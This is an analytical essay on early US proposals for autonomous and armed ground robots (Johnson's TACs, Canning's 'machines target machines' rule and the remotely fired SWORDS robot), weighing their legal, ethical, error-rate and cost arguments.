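Johnson gave the fullest public account of his ideas in *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article in AFCEA's military communications magazine. His "tactical autonomous combatants", or TACs, included many machines that would never fire a weapon. He reasoned that everyone on a battlefield is a combatant, including the people who handle supplies and radios, so a robot doing one of their jobs is a combatant too. TACs could be driverless supply vehicles, ambulances, minesweepers or surveillance aircraft,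 as well as mines that moved to avoid detection. Richards added that some would look like insects and others would be software with no body.

Under the law of war, by contrast, medics and ambulances are not combatants, and an enemy must not attack them. The broad label "autonomous combatants" also hid the disagreement over weapons, because a person who wanted robots to carry the wounded could appear to support such combatants in general.

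Johnson was also vague about control. He expected people to keep planning wars and campaigns while robots took over many jobs in individual fights. A commander would give a group of TACs a broad mission, and they would work out together how to complete it within rules of engagement that programmers had already given them. Johnson called this "adjustable autonomy or supervised autonomy". Adjustable autonomy lets a person change how independently a machine acts as the situation changes, for example by letting it drive itself across empty desert and taking over the steering in a town. Neither the press release nor the interview specifies whether a person would have to approve each shot, which is the main question about control of an armed robot.

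Johnson also gave different impressions of how many soldiers would remain. In the press release he spoke of replacing humans wherever the machines were capable enough, but he told AFCEA that TACs would not replace humans on the battlefield. He compared TACs to the first tanks, which were of little use to generals who treated them as mounted cavalry. Both statements can be true if robots take over some jobs and create new ones.

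He said TACs should be used only if they served national security at least as well as people did, saved lives by moving people out of danger, and cost less. If soldiers had to repair the robots under fire, much of the benefit would disappear. These conditions were sensible, but the press release presented robots as already meeting them.

### Fearless, fast and cheap

Johnson argued that robots lack human weaknesses. They do not get hungry or tired, and "Dear John" letters do not distract them. They would keep advancing under artillery fire that makes soldiers hunker down. Four or five soldiers may leave the fight to get a wounded one to safety, but machines would carry on. Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010) attributes a blunter version to him: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

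Fear and exhaustion cause some of soldiers' mistakes, but a robot that stays alert for thirty hours can still mistake a broom for a rifle. Machines also malfunction. Hilliker (2010), in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, a Naval War College paper, cites an automated anti-aircraft gun that fired until its 500-round magazine was empty during a South African exercise in 2007, killing nine people and wounding 14. Hilliker, a Navy officer, makes a better argument from the robot's lack of fear than Johnson did. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire while under attack until the target is confirmed. A remote-controlled robot offers the same advantage, because its operator is somewhere safe.

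The case for speed was simpler. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2005), Guetlein, an Air Force major, divided an attack into six steps, from finding the target to assessing the damage. He argued that autonomous weapons could cut the total time from hours to minutes and eventually to seconds, and he expected the human in the loop to become the "weakest link". That is plausible for a ship under missile attack. In a street, however, a fast decision is useful only if it is correct, and a faster attack leaves less time in which somebody might notice a mistake. Guetlein assumed from the start that the United States could already field such weapons, so his paper does little to show whether they would choose the right targets.

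He also wrote that unmanned systems cost a third as much as crewed ones to buy and two-thirds as much to operate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* reported a less favorable view of large aircraft, in which the money saved by removing the pilot is spent on the communication links needed to control the aircraft remotely, so the result is "a wash". If that is right, robots become much cheaper only when they are given more autonomy and so need less communication. Planners would then have a financial reason to take people out of the loop, even if they had no other reason to do so.

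Whether a robot is cheap also depends on how an army uses it. Johnson imagined sending robots against a machine-gun nest, and being willing to lose them all, to make the attack easier for the soldiers who followed. The Marines' Gladiator cost $400,000 fully loaded, according to Singer, so sacrificing 30 of them, roughly one for each soldier in a platoon, would cost $12 million. That may be worth spending to save 30 lives, but an army could not afford to do it every day.

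The claim that robots save soldiers' lives was the best supported, because of PackBot and Talon. Johnson proposed also using robots to screen cars at checkpoints in Iraq before they reached the soldiers, and to enter areas with suspected chemical or radiological contamination. Most of this work, like searching caves, does not require a gun. The claim also leaves out everyone except one side's soldiers, such as a nervous driver who is put in danger when a checkpoint robot mistakes him for a bomber.

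### Fighting to the last machine

Johnson said military planners commonly assume that a force can no longer fight effectively once it has lost 35 percent of its strength. Robots would keep fighting until the enemy had destroyed every one. On those assumptions, an enemy could stop 100 soldiers by killing or wounding 35 of them, but would have to destroy all 100 robots.

The comparison favors the robots too much. Besides losing courage, a unit that has lost a third of its people may have lost its commander, its radio operators or the team covering one side of a street. A networked group of robots could be weakened in the same way by losing the few machines that carry its best sensors, and an enemy who jammed the network might disable much of the group without hitting any of them. Johnson admitted that his team was unsure how electronic warfare would affect TACs, though he expected some autonomy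 to let them finish their missions.

Such a force also raises a moral problem if soldiers have to fight it. Armies that retreat or surrender after heavy losses end battles while many people on both sides are still alive. Richards said the United States had been fortunate that its opponents gave up after losing far less than 35 percent, and he found the prospect of an enemy that fought until nothing was left "scary". He also expected all countries eventually to have large numbers of TACs. If so, the advantage would be temporary, and American soldiers would one day face such an enemy.

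### Is cheaper war an argument for or against?

Johnson called the American reluctance to lose soldiers "one of the biggest weaknesses we have". An enemy who could not defeat US forces could still kill a few soldiers each day until people at home demanded a withdrawal. If the losses were machines, the country could hold out longer. The enemy would also have to decide whether destroying machines was worth dying for, and Johnson guessed that it was not.

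The obvious reply is that this reluctance also restrains governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would accept 200 deaths among its own soldiers to achieve some aim abroad, but its generals expect 500, so it stays out. If robots reduced the expected deaths to 50, it would go to war. The war might also kill 5,000 local civilians, whom the government's calculation left out. The same reasoning applies whether the aim is to stop a massacre or to seize an oilfield.

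Robots therefore let a government fight wars that it had previously thought were not worth its soldiers' lives. That is good if fear of casualties had mostly been preventing rescues or letting aggressors wait until democracies lost patience, and bad if it had mostly been preventing foolish wars. Johnson's own example was the occupation of Iraq. Many Americans later came to regard that war as a mistake, and if they are right, public pressure to leave was useful.

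Johnson's argument from deterrence was better. He thought that if China or North Korea doubted that Americans would risk their lives, the option of sending machines would remove the doubt. A credible threat can prevent a war, which would save lives on both sides. But machines may also make a promise to defend an ally less convincing. American troops in South Korea deter an attack partly because killing them would make it very hard for the United States to stay out. Losing some robots would create much less pressure to respond.

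An enemy unwilling to die fighting robots could also attack softer targets, such as supply drivers, local allies or civilians. On balance, political endurance is a good reason to use robots in a war that is already justified, but a poor reason to build them, because governments fighting unjustified wars would benefit from it too. The argument applies equally to remote-controlled robots.

### The need to be first

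Both men thought that other countries would build fighting robots whatever the United States did. "We can be at the vanguard, or we can lag behind," Richards said, and lagging might mean facing a lethal robotic force one day. Johnson added that being first would help US forces learn how to counter such robots. Bob Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist, made a similar argument in Army News Service's *Robots* (2016), warning that without its own machines the Army would not even understand what the enemy was doing.

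The argument is strong for research but weaker for fielding weapons. An army can learn much about countering robots by building prototypes and attacking them in exercises. A country that fields them first also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and may lower its standards to keep its lead. Someone on the programmers' forum remarked that people had said the same about the bow. JoeSox answered that the longbow had helped make England a world power, which is a fair point in Richards's favor.

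Richards thought the biggest obstacle was military culture, and he argued that the armed forces had already accepted quite autonomous weapons such as Patriot batteries and ships' close-in guns. Patriot was an unfortunate example because its batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq only months earlier.

Johnson described a similar obstacle as a "can't do" loop. People don't believe robots can do something, so they don't plan for it. Without a plan nobody runs experiments, and without experiments nobody can tell engineers what to build. Researchers then shelve the technology that would have proved the doubters wrong. This probably happened to some projects, but it does not explain why the Army's well-funded robot scout failed. Sometimes people doubt that a machine will work because the problem is hard.

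Johnson put long-lasting power first among the remaining technical problems, and the press release named power and artificial intelligence as two of the biggest. Neither account discusses how a robot would tell a fighter from a bystander, although one of Johnson's examples depends on that ability.

### The gunman in Baghdad

Johnson told AFCEA that engineers could already develop a machine that would detect a gunshot in a city, locate the shooter to within one meter and fire back within a fraction of a second. He said this would make attacking US forces much riskier, because anyone who shot at them would die, probably before he could drop his weapon and run.

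A machine can locate a shot with several microphones. The sound reaches each of them at a slightly different time, and the differences give its direction. Lines drawn in the directions measured from two separate places cross at the shooter. To locate the shooter to within one meter at 200 meters, the machine must measure the direction to within about 0.3 degrees. If the microphones are a meter apart, it must detect time differences of about 15 millionths of a second. Electronics can do this, but in a street the sound also bounces off walls, and the echoes arrive from the wrong directions.

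The claim that the gunman would already be dead is too strong. The sound of the muzzle blast takes about 0.6 seconds to travel 200 meters, and the return bullet takes roughly a quarter of a second. Even if the robot computed and aimed instantly, the gunman would have most of a second to duck.

Accuracy to one meter does not guarantee a hit either. A circle with a radius of one meter covers about three square meters, and a standing adult fills perhaps half a square meter. A single bullet landing at random within the circle would hit the person about one time in six. To be confident of a kill, the robot would need to fire a burst or a small explosive, which would endanger anybody nearby.

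Whether the shot is lawful depends on facts that are mostly not in the sound. Before the robot fires, all of the following must be true:

- The noise was a gunshot, not a firework, an engine backfiring or a recording.
- The person who fired is a lawful target: an enemy fighter, or a civilian who has lost protection by joining the fighting. An allied soldier or a guest firing into the air at a wedding is not.
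- The person now at that spot is still the shooter, and he has not surrendered or become too badly wounded to fight.
- The shot is proportionate, counting any civilians behind thin walls.
- Those responsible for the attack have taken feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a less destructive weapon where one would do.

Microphones help with the first condition and, if they detect the bullet's path, give some evidence about the second. They cannot identify a uniform, raised hands or a family in the next room. Computers could help estimate the harm to civilians. Guetlein noted that planners already combined blast calculations with population data, and he thought autonomous weapons could do hundreds of these calculations in real time. But average population data don't show who is in a particular room at a given moment.

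The rule of firing only at people who fire first has merit. Shooting at soldiers is much better evidence of hostility than looking suspicious, and as Singer notes, a robot entering a dark room can wait for that evidence without risking a soldier's life. People also make serious mistakes when judging who is hostile. Singer describes an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan in 2002 who saw flashes below, believed he was under fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb without the required permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise, and the bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. A robot following Johnson's rule could make the same mistake if it had poor information.

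Even a small error rate adds up if the machine fires often. If each return shot has a probability *p* of being aimed at someone who is not a lawful target, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* shots is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Return shots | Chance of at least one error if *p* is 1 in 100 | Chance of at least one error if *p* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
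| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

If 20 robots each returned fire five times a day, with an error rate of 1 in 100, they would wrongly shoot at about one person a day. The errors would probably come in clusters, because every robot would run the same software and might misjudge the same event, such as a wedding.

A rate of 1 in 100 is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because most loud bangs in a city are not attacks. Suppose the robots hear 1,000 bangs in a day, of which 50 are hostile shots, and they correctly identify 99 percent of the hostile shots and 99 percent of the harmless noises. They would then fire at about 50 attackers and at the sources of about 10 harmless noises, so about one return shot in six would be wrong.

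These numbers are assumptions, and soldiers make mistakes too. Johnson's condition was that robots do at least as well as people, but he gave no error rate for either in the interview. Error rates per shot would not be enough for the comparison, because total errors also depend on how often each fires. If soldiers returned fire 20 times a day and were wrong 2 percent of the time, they would make an error every two or three days. Robots that fired 100 times a day and were wrong 1 percent of the time would make one every day. Johnson wanted a machine that would answer every shot, so it is a serious possibility that robots would make more errors overall despite a lower error rate.

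An enemy could also fire once from a school window and leave, and a machine that always shoots back would then fire on the school. Hilliker expected news of a wrongful killing by a robot to do disproportionate damage in a war for public support. He recommended autonomous lethal weapons only when reducing casualties mattered more than avoiding that damage. Baghdad was a poor place for them by that standard. Another Naval War College paper, *Pandora's Box*, advised commanders not to use lethally armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan at all, and rejected the argument that they would save money and personnel.

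Johnson's example also undermines his case for speed. If the gunman is shooting at a robot, the robot can take several bullets while somebody checks who is firing. Speed matters more when he is shooting at soldiers, but even then the machine can locate him at once and leave the decision to a person. Singer describes a version of PackBot called REDOWL that used sound and lasers to find a sniper and an infrared beam to mark him. Finding the shooter is the part of Johnson's idea that machines do well, and soldiers could look at the marked window before deciding whether to shoot.

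## The Navy proposal that machines target weapons and not people

Seven weeks after Joint Forces Command announced its forecast of autonomous robots on the battlefield, Navy engineers met government lawyers to discuss what it would take for such robots to fire on their own. The engineers worked at the Dahlgren Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a weapons laboratory in Virginia that had begun studying autonomous firing in late 2002. One of them, John Canning, later proposed that machines be allowed to attack weapons on their own, but that a person decide on any attack against people. Project Alpha had not explained how a robot would tell a fighter from a bystander, and Canning hoped that under his rule a robot would not need to.

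### Engineers and lawyers

The Navy's earlier studies contained little about arming robots. *A definitive work on factors impacting the arming of unmanned vehicles*, a forum post by Grey Havoc, reproduces long extracts from a 2005 Dahlgren report that reviewed those studies. One, published in June 2001, found uses for unmanned systems across the main naval missions but did not discuss weapons in detail. A Navy advisory panel that worked from June 2002 to March 2003 called the machines' combat potential virtually unlimited, but also gave few details. According to the Dahlgren report, Americans' expectation of few casualties favored sending machines, but officials feared that autonomous machines would go out of control and kill the wrong people. The armed Predator drone's successes in Afghanistan and Yemen had reduced that fear somewhat.

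The engineers met the lawyers at Dahlgren on September 23, 2003. *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (Canning, 2009) reports that the engineers wanted to know how to produce fully autonomous systems that "could decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". They expected the law to be a major obstacle, so they invited the Pentagon's Office of General Counsel and the international law division of the Judge Advocate General, who heads the Navy's uniformed lawyers.

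Most of what is public about the lawyers' position comes from Canning. According to Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, the Navy's lawyers were going to require a person in the loop for any armed robot designed to target people. A robot designed to target the "bow" or the "arrow", but not the "archer", might be allowed to fire by itself. The bow is the weapon, such as a rifle, tank or warship; the arrow is whatever it fires; and the archer is the person using it. The lawyers had not approved any particular robot, and Canning stated that his views were not the Navy's official position.

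*The Problematic Nexus*, a 2003 paper on unmanned combat aircraft, was similarly cautious. It recommended keeping a person in the loop "for now", restricting lethal autonomous operations and using non-lethal weapons.

### The three questions of a legal review

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every weapon that the US military acquires. In a 2006 briefing, Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, listed the three main questions that the lawyers ask:

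1. Does the weapon cause needless suffering, or suffering out of proportion to the military advantage? (Severe suffering alone does not make a weapon unlawful.)
2. Can its users control it well enough to direct it against lawful targets?
3. Does a particular treaty or US law prohibit it?

For a tracked robot with an ordinary machine gun, the first question has the same answer whether a soldier or software fires the gun, because the bullets cause the same wounds. The third was also easy to answer in 2003, because no treaty specifically banned autonomous weapons. The second is harder, because software that fires by itself must do the operator's job of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Canning therefore called discrimination the critical issue for armed autonomous systems.

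Distinguishing combatants from civilians was critical in practice as well as in law. Insurgents in Iraq dressed like everyone else, and Canning and Dabringer noted that human troops already struggled to identify them. After talking to the lawyers, Canning thought a machine that targeted people by itself was unlikely to pass a review.

But a review judges a weapon by its intended use, since soldiers can use any lawful weapon illegally. The second question could have different answers for two identical robots if one was meant to hunt riflemen and the other missile launchers. Canning's proposal used this by giving the robot a job that didn't require recognizing an insurgent, so the Navy wouldn't have to wait for software that could.

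### How the concept would work

In the mode Canning described as letting machines target other machines, a robot would search the battlefield for weapons and identify them with a combination of radar, infrared and other sensors. It would warn the enemy, perhaps through a powerful loudspeaker, that it was about to attack his weapon, and give him a chance to abandon it. If he did not, the robot could drive him away with a non-lethal device such as Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin. The robot would then destroy the weapon.

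If commanders wanted to attack people, for example to disable an enemy headquarters, a human operator would take control of the robot and decide when to fire. A switch that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" would move the robot between the two modes. He did not say who would set the switch, or whether a robot in the first mode would have to call for an operator when an enemy refused to let go of his rifle.

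Canning used two charts to compare what the law allows with what he would allow a machine to do alone. The table combines them and adds an example of each situation.

| Is the person a lawful target? | Is the thing a lawful target? | Example | What the law lets forces target | What the machine may target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A soldier firing a mortar | Both | The thing |
| No | Yes | A civilian walking past a missile launcher | The thing | The thing |
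| Yes | No | An unarmed soldier outside a shop | The person | Nothing |
| No | No | A family at home | Nothing | Nothing |

The rules for the machine differ from the law only in the first and third rows, where the person is a lawful target. Canning wrote that an autonomous machine "won't" target the soldier outside the shop, as a matter of choice, and "can't" target the family, because the law forbids it. The charts cover distinction but not proportionality, which could still rule out an attack on the launcher in the second row.

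The law does not make the proposal's distinction between targeting weapons and targeting the people who use them. Canning quoted Major R. Craig Burton, an Air Force lawyer, who said that in many situations US forces could target a person holding a gun, or the gun, and "legally there's no difference". The arguments for the distinction are that sensors are better at recognizing tanks than intentions, and that the public may find an attack on a weapon easier to accept.

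### The precedents

Canning argued that the United States had already accepted weapons of this kind. One was the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, in service from 1983 to about 1992. A crew fired it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Near the ship's expected position, the missile weaved back and forth, searching for the ship's radar signals and scanning with its own radar until it locked on to a target. Another was CAPTOR, a sea mine used from 1979 to 2000, which listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one, but ignored surface ships. Aegis, the air-defense system on many Navy warships, has an "Auto-Special" mode that can handle every step from detecting an attacker to deciding whether to fire again. Canning also listed Phalanx and Patriot.

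These weapons show that the military had accepted machines that complete an attack by themselves. CNAS (2021) similarly describes US munitions that could finish the whole attack sequence once a person had fired them. But these examples do not show that the lawyers had accepted such weapons because they attacked objects rather than people. The Navy's legal handbook, which Canning quoted, permits missiles fired beyond the horizon if their sensors or outside targeting data are good enough to tell targets apart. A weapon can meet that standard at sea because it has few kinds of object to choose between. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) points out that most older weapons of this sort were defensive, often stayed in one place near their operators, and could attack only limited types of target. Tomahawk was an exception because it traveled a long way to look for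 a ship, but it searched open water, and none of the precedents involved a robot moving through a town.

These systems could also kill people. A submarine is a weapon with people inside, and most of them would probably die if CAPTOR's torpedo hit it. Canning acknowledged this, calling such deaths a secondary consequence of attacking the weapon. Patriot is a worse precedent for him because it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The aircraft was a weapon, as his rule requires, but a friendly one, so a machine that attacks only weapons must still distinguish friendly weapons from enemy ones.

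Canning's comparison of land mines also supports his proposal less than it seems to. Most countries have given up anti-personnel mines, which target people, while anti-tank mines, which target weapons, are much less controversial. But Canning wrote in the 2006 briefing that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades, and anti-tank mines can too. Canning and Dabringer's later objection, that an anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, fits the distinction better.

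### One operator for every robot

Canning wanted armed robots to fire autonomously partly to save money. If a person must control every shot, he argued, an operator is effectively "welded" to each robot. That may be affordable for ten robots, but he thought it would make large numbers of them too expensive and too slow. Canning and Dabringer noted that personnel are typically the largest cost over a military system's life. A remotely controlled robot still needs a paid operator, and the machine itself is an added expense.

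Suppose an army keeps 100 armed robots on duty around the clock, each with its own operator. Filling one post at all hours takes about five people, allowing for shifts, leave and training, so the army would need 500 operators. If each costs $100,000 a year, the army would pay $50 million a year for operators. That is more than the robots themselves would cost, which is $40 million at the $400,000 that Singer gave for a loaded Gladiator. If one operator could supervise ten robots at a time, the army would need 50 operators and pay $5 million a year.

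Robots need more staff than just operators, though. If each robot also needs one mechanic, staffing falls from 600 people to 150, a reduction of three-quarters rather than nine-tenths. Canning and Dabringer acknowledged that drones had come to need more people to maintain and operate them because they could watch an area for long periods.

The calculation also combines steering with firing. A robot that drives itself needs a person only to approve its shots. If each of ten robots requests permission to fire once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to consider, one operator can handle all ten in 20 minutes of each hour. If the enemy attacks all ten at once, the last robot in line would wait 20 minutes for an answer, which is too long for the arrangement to work. The cost argument is therefore strong against steering each robot by hand but much weaker against human approval of each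 shot, except in large battles where many robots meet the enemy at once. Canning went further and claimed that widespread use of fully autonomous armed systems would be impossible without his concept.

### A rifleman, a tank and a farmer

Canning and Dabringer distinguish a weapon the enemy carries, such as a rifle, from one he rides in, such as a tank. Canning's "dream machine" for the first case would march up to an enemy soldier, take the rifle out of his hands, saw it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, give him back the pieces and tell him to have a nice day.

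No such machine existed, and a robot with a gun or a missile cannot do anything so delicate. A rifle ready to fire rests against its owner's cheek and shoulder, so a shot that misses it by a few inches may kill him, and an explosive that destroys it almost certainly will. In 2007 The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* argued that, given Burton's remark, a robot could decide to destroy an AK-47 without asking anyone and treat the death of the man holding it as collateral damage. This is the most damaging criticism of the concept as Canning first presented it. He wrote that an enemy could abandon his weapon and live, or keep using it and die. In the second case the machine has killed a person without human approval, even if its software lists the target as a rifle.

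Canning could avoid this by requiring an operator's approval whenever someone is holding the weapon. His rule would then protect people much better, but it would save less labor because most fighters in Iraq carried their weapons.

The rule suits a tank better. A tank is large and distinctive, and civilians do not keep one for self-defense. The robot could disable it without destroying it. A "mission kill", such as a hole through the barrel of the main gun, would make it useless for fighting, and a "mobility kill" would stop it from moving. The crew might survive either, and they would be lawful targets in any case. The robot would still have to recognize an enemy tank and hit a small part of it, which is difficult, but it would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

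The Register also doubted that the rule could work in air defense. Radar has trouble distinguishing a crewed jet from a missile, and a ship might be destroyed while asking a human for permission to fire. This objection is mistaken, because Canning did not require permission to attack a crewed weapon. His rule treats a jet as a weapon even with a pilot aboard, so the machine could shoot it down immediately. "Let the machines target machines" therefore permits a good deal of killing.

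The farmer with a shotgun is the hardest case. He is a civilian, and if he uses his gun only against foxes, it is not a lawful target. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If his neighbor keeps an identical shotgun for ambushing patrols, that gun may well qualify. The two guns look the same on any sensor and differ only in how their owners use them. The robot therefore has to judge the owners, which Canning's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

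*Building a Better WarBot*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2008), raised the same problem with the example of a tribesman who carries an AK-47 out of local custom. Sparrow also imagined a mortar firing from a hospital car park. The mortar is plainly a military weapon, but attacking it could kill so many patients and visitors that the attack would be disproportionate. He concluded that an army unwilling to take such risks could use these machines only in limited circumstances. That seems right, and the limits would exclude much of the work that ground robots were doing in Iraq.

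### Warnings, surrender and deception

Canning's best answer to the case of the farmer is the warning. If the farmer puts down his shotgun, the robot's mistake leaves him alive but without his gun. A robot can also take the risk of waiting for his response.

But civilians may disobey because they are deaf, do not understand the language, or need the gun for protection against bandits. Suppose a robot warns 100 armed men, 90 of them civilians and 10 insurgents, and 80 percent of the civilians and half of the insurgents put down their weapons. Of the 23 men still armed, 18 would be civilians, so ignoring the warning would be poor evidence of hostility. These proportions are invented, but civilians will outnumber insurgents among those still armed wherever most armed men are civilians and the insurgents are not much more likely to keep their guns. The warnings would still be useful if a human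 operator made the next decision, because the operator would have 23 cases to consider instead of 100.

A warning also gives an enemy time to shoot at the robot. Canning expected robots to draw fire and proposed armor, spare components and defenses against incoming rockets. He also suggested that a robot could "kill the source" of the fire, because the attacker had already shown hostile intent. In a city, the source is usually a person with a gun. The suggestion resembles Johnson's instant reply to a gunman in Baghdad, and it is hard to reconcile with leaving attacks on people to humans.

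Sparrow pointed out that even a weapon that reliably recognizes tanks or ships may attack a crew who have signaled that they want to surrender. If a tank's crew have left, the rule works well, since the machine can destroy the empty tank. If they are still inside, waving a white cloth from the hatch, a sensor designed to find tanks will detect much the same thing, and destroying the tank would kill people who are no longer lawful targets. Sparrow thought that, without a remarkable breakthrough in artificial intelligence, a human would have to stay in the loop before a robot used lethal force.

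The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, writing in 2012, also listed wounded and surrendered fighters among the people whom autonomous weapons could not reliably recognize. He gave the Israeli Harpy as an example of a weapon with a weak form of discrimination. Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. It targets the radar and not the people operating it, as Canning wanted, but it cannot tell from the radar signal who is standing beside the antenna.

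An enemy could place a real or dummy weapon among civilians so that the robot would attack it. Canning worried that political support for the robots could disappear almost instantly if someone tricked them into killing the wrong people. He proposed that they record and transmit their sensor data before and during every attack, much as police cars film traffic stops, so that the military could show how the enemy had deceived them. Sparrow also wanted such records, so that investigators could establish who was responsible when something went wrong.

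Recordings are a good idea for any armed robot, but they do not prevent the deaths. They may also come too late to save political support if it vanishes as quickly as Canning feared. He described them as evidence of the enemy's guilt, but they could equally show that nobody had deceived the robot and its software had made a mistake.

### Later arguments for the same line

Canning and Dabringer preferred machines that target weapons to Ronald Arkin's proposal for software that would apply the rules of war to human targets, partly because they doubted that anyone could find all the bugs in such software. Opponents of autonomous weapons have drawn a similar line between people and things for different reasons. *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, argues against weapons that use sensors to select human targets. One of its examples is the "signature strike", a drone attack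 on men whose identities are unknown but whose behavior fits a pattern associated with terrorism. A person still intervened before each strike, but critics objected that the categories used to pick targets did not match the legal ones closely enough. "Man carrying a rifle" does not match them closely either, and "rifle" has much the same problem if a man is holding it.

Sparrow later became more sympathetic to autonomous targeting, arguing in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for allowing it in specific, restricted domains was stronger than critics had usually acknowledged. He still thought there was something ethically wrong with it. Deep water where a mine detects submarines by sound is a plausible candidate for such a domain, but a market where a robot searches for rifles is not.

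## SWORDS, the bomb-disposal robot given a machine gun

Army engineers were working on SWORDS, an armed version of the Talon robot, while Canning was working out what a machine might lawfully target by itself. The name stood for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Direct-action System, or one of several variations on that. SWORDS could not target anything without a soldier, who drove, aimed and fired it, so the dispute over it was almost entirely about whether a ground robot should carry a weapon at all.

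### From the bomb squad to the gun

Sebasto (2005), in *Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems*, traced the project to a bomb-disposal unit in the field that wanted to clear cave entrances of enemy fighters as well as explosives. Anthony Sebasto was a technology manager at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons center in New Jersey. Soldiers there reinforced a Talon's arm and attached weapons the Army already owned, a four-shot rocket launcher and a six-barreled grenade launcher. They finished two demonstrators in little more than a month. The robot accurately fired 28 rockets in preliminary trials, according to Colucci's *Explosive ordnance disposal robots outfitted with weapons*. Foster-Miller, Talon's maker, had built prototype mortars and grenade dispensers for DARPA in the late 1990s, but the government lost interest.

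The soldiers who tried PackBot in 2002 had apparently not asked for a gun, but two years later some troops did. Robert Quinn, who ran Foster-Miller's Talon business, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* that soldiers told him their brothers were dying and that they wanted weapons on the robot. Quinn had an obvious interest in saying so, but others also reported the demand. StrategyPage's *Angst Over Arming Robots* (2006) explained that infantry can move much faster than a small robot, so sending an unarmed one ahead slows them down. The soldiers thought the wait would be worthwhile more often if the robot could shoot open a locked door or fight whoever was behind it.

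To make the demonstrators more useful, the engineers replaced the Talon's arm with a motorized gun cradle that another company had designed for sharpshooting from a tripod. Quinn and Sebasto said that arming the Talon took six months and cost about $2 million. The cradle could hold an M16 rifle, an M249 or M240 machine gun, or a .50-caliber sniper rifle, and other mounts held grenade launchers and anti-tank rockets. Each robot cost about $200,000. The version meant for Iraq carried the M249, a light machine gun, with 200 to 350 rounds, depending on the account. At the gun's full rate of fire, even 350 rounds would last less than half a minute, and someone would then have to go out to reload it.

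A Stryker brigade, an infantry unit with wheeled armored vehicles, saw a first demonstration of the robot at Fort Lewis in fiscal 2003 and evaluated it in Kuwait in fiscal 2004. Sebasto did not name the month of the evaluation, but fiscal 2004 began in October 2003, which is consistent with the reported date of December 2003. After these trials, the engineers moved from rockets and grenades to rifles and machine guns.

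### How a soldier fired it

The operator could control the robot from up to 800 meters away with a clear view of it, but from only 100 to 200 meters if something stood in between. He used a 30-pound control unit with a video screen and two joysticks. To fire, he drove the robot into position using its day or night cameras and stopped. He then switched to the camera behind the gun's telescopic sight and moved the cradle until the crosshair was on the target. Finally, he armed the gun in the required sequence and pressed the firing button.

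The arming step also protected against stray signals. According to a 2008 article in the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons, the gun cradle used encrypted commands and needed a 120-bit authentication code before it would work. There are more than a trillion trillion trillion such codes, so radio noise would practically never produce the right one by chance.

The soldier, not the robot, had to notice the target, identify it, decide whether to attack and judge the result. Charlie Dean, who managed Foster-Miller's advanced robots, and Michael Zecca, the Army's project officer, called this arrangement "gunner in the loop" in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006). Quinn said the only difference from ordinary shooting was that the soldier's weapon was up to half a mile away instead of at his shoulder.

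Quinn claimed that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 meters could hit a nickel with SWORDS. A steady mount does remove errors from breathing and jerking the trigger, but a nickel at 300 meters is about 0.004 degrees across, and an ordinary machine gun scatters its bullets much more widely than that. The operator also had to aim through a camera, and probably saw less than a soldier on the spot would have. In the Army's tests, operators had trouble aligning the sight and finding and tracking targets until they had more training, and they had no instrument to measure range.

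Firing by screen and joystick was not new either. American crews already used motorized gun mounts on the roofs of their vehicles, which they aimed and fired from inside, and Sebasto called these "combat proven". SWORDS operated away from its crew, so every command had to travel by radio, which caused many of the safety problems.

### Late commands and the kill switch

Early versions of SWORDS sometimes ignored commands or obeyed them as much as eight seconds late. The project's leaders blamed transmission problems. The eight-second figure comes from Strange Horizons, which relayed interviews that Noah Shachtman of Wired conducted with those leaders.

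An eight-second delay is dangerous when firing a machine gun. If the operator sees a man with a rocket launcher in a doorway and presses the button, the man may have stepped inside by the time the gun fires, and somebody who was 11 meters down the street may have walked into the crosshair. The gun would then kill the wrong person, even though the operator's decision was lawful and the robot carried it out exactly. A delay in steering is also dangerous, because at full speed the robot would travel 56 feet before obeying an order to stop.

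The engineers changed the robot so that it acted on a command only if the command arrived right away. A bad link would then prevent a shot rather than delay it. This is safer for bystanders, but it could leave soldiers without covering fire when they are relying on the robot. The change also doesn't help when video arrives late, because the operator can still send a prompt command based on an old picture. The Army found several cases of radio interference and lost video in its tests, but Dean and Zecca reported that none caused a safety problem.

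The engineers made other changes at the Army's request. The control unit now warned the operator when communications were getting worse. The robot could no longer fire while driving, because the cradle could not keep the gun steady on the move. The engineers also added a kill switch. "Now we can kill the unit if it goes crazy," Zecca explained. The switch worked beyond the robot's normal control range, since a runaway robot may already have left that range.

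Iraq was a hard place to test a radio-controlled armed robot because American convoys jammed radio signals to stop insurgents from setting off roadside bombs, and jamming can also cut the link to a robot. Strange Horizons noted that the codes protected the gun but perhaps not the tracks, so interference might make the robot turn unexpectedly while carrying a loaded weapon. It also raised the possibility of problems if two robots close together used the same codes. Both concerns were reasonable, but there is no report of either problem occurring in Iraq.

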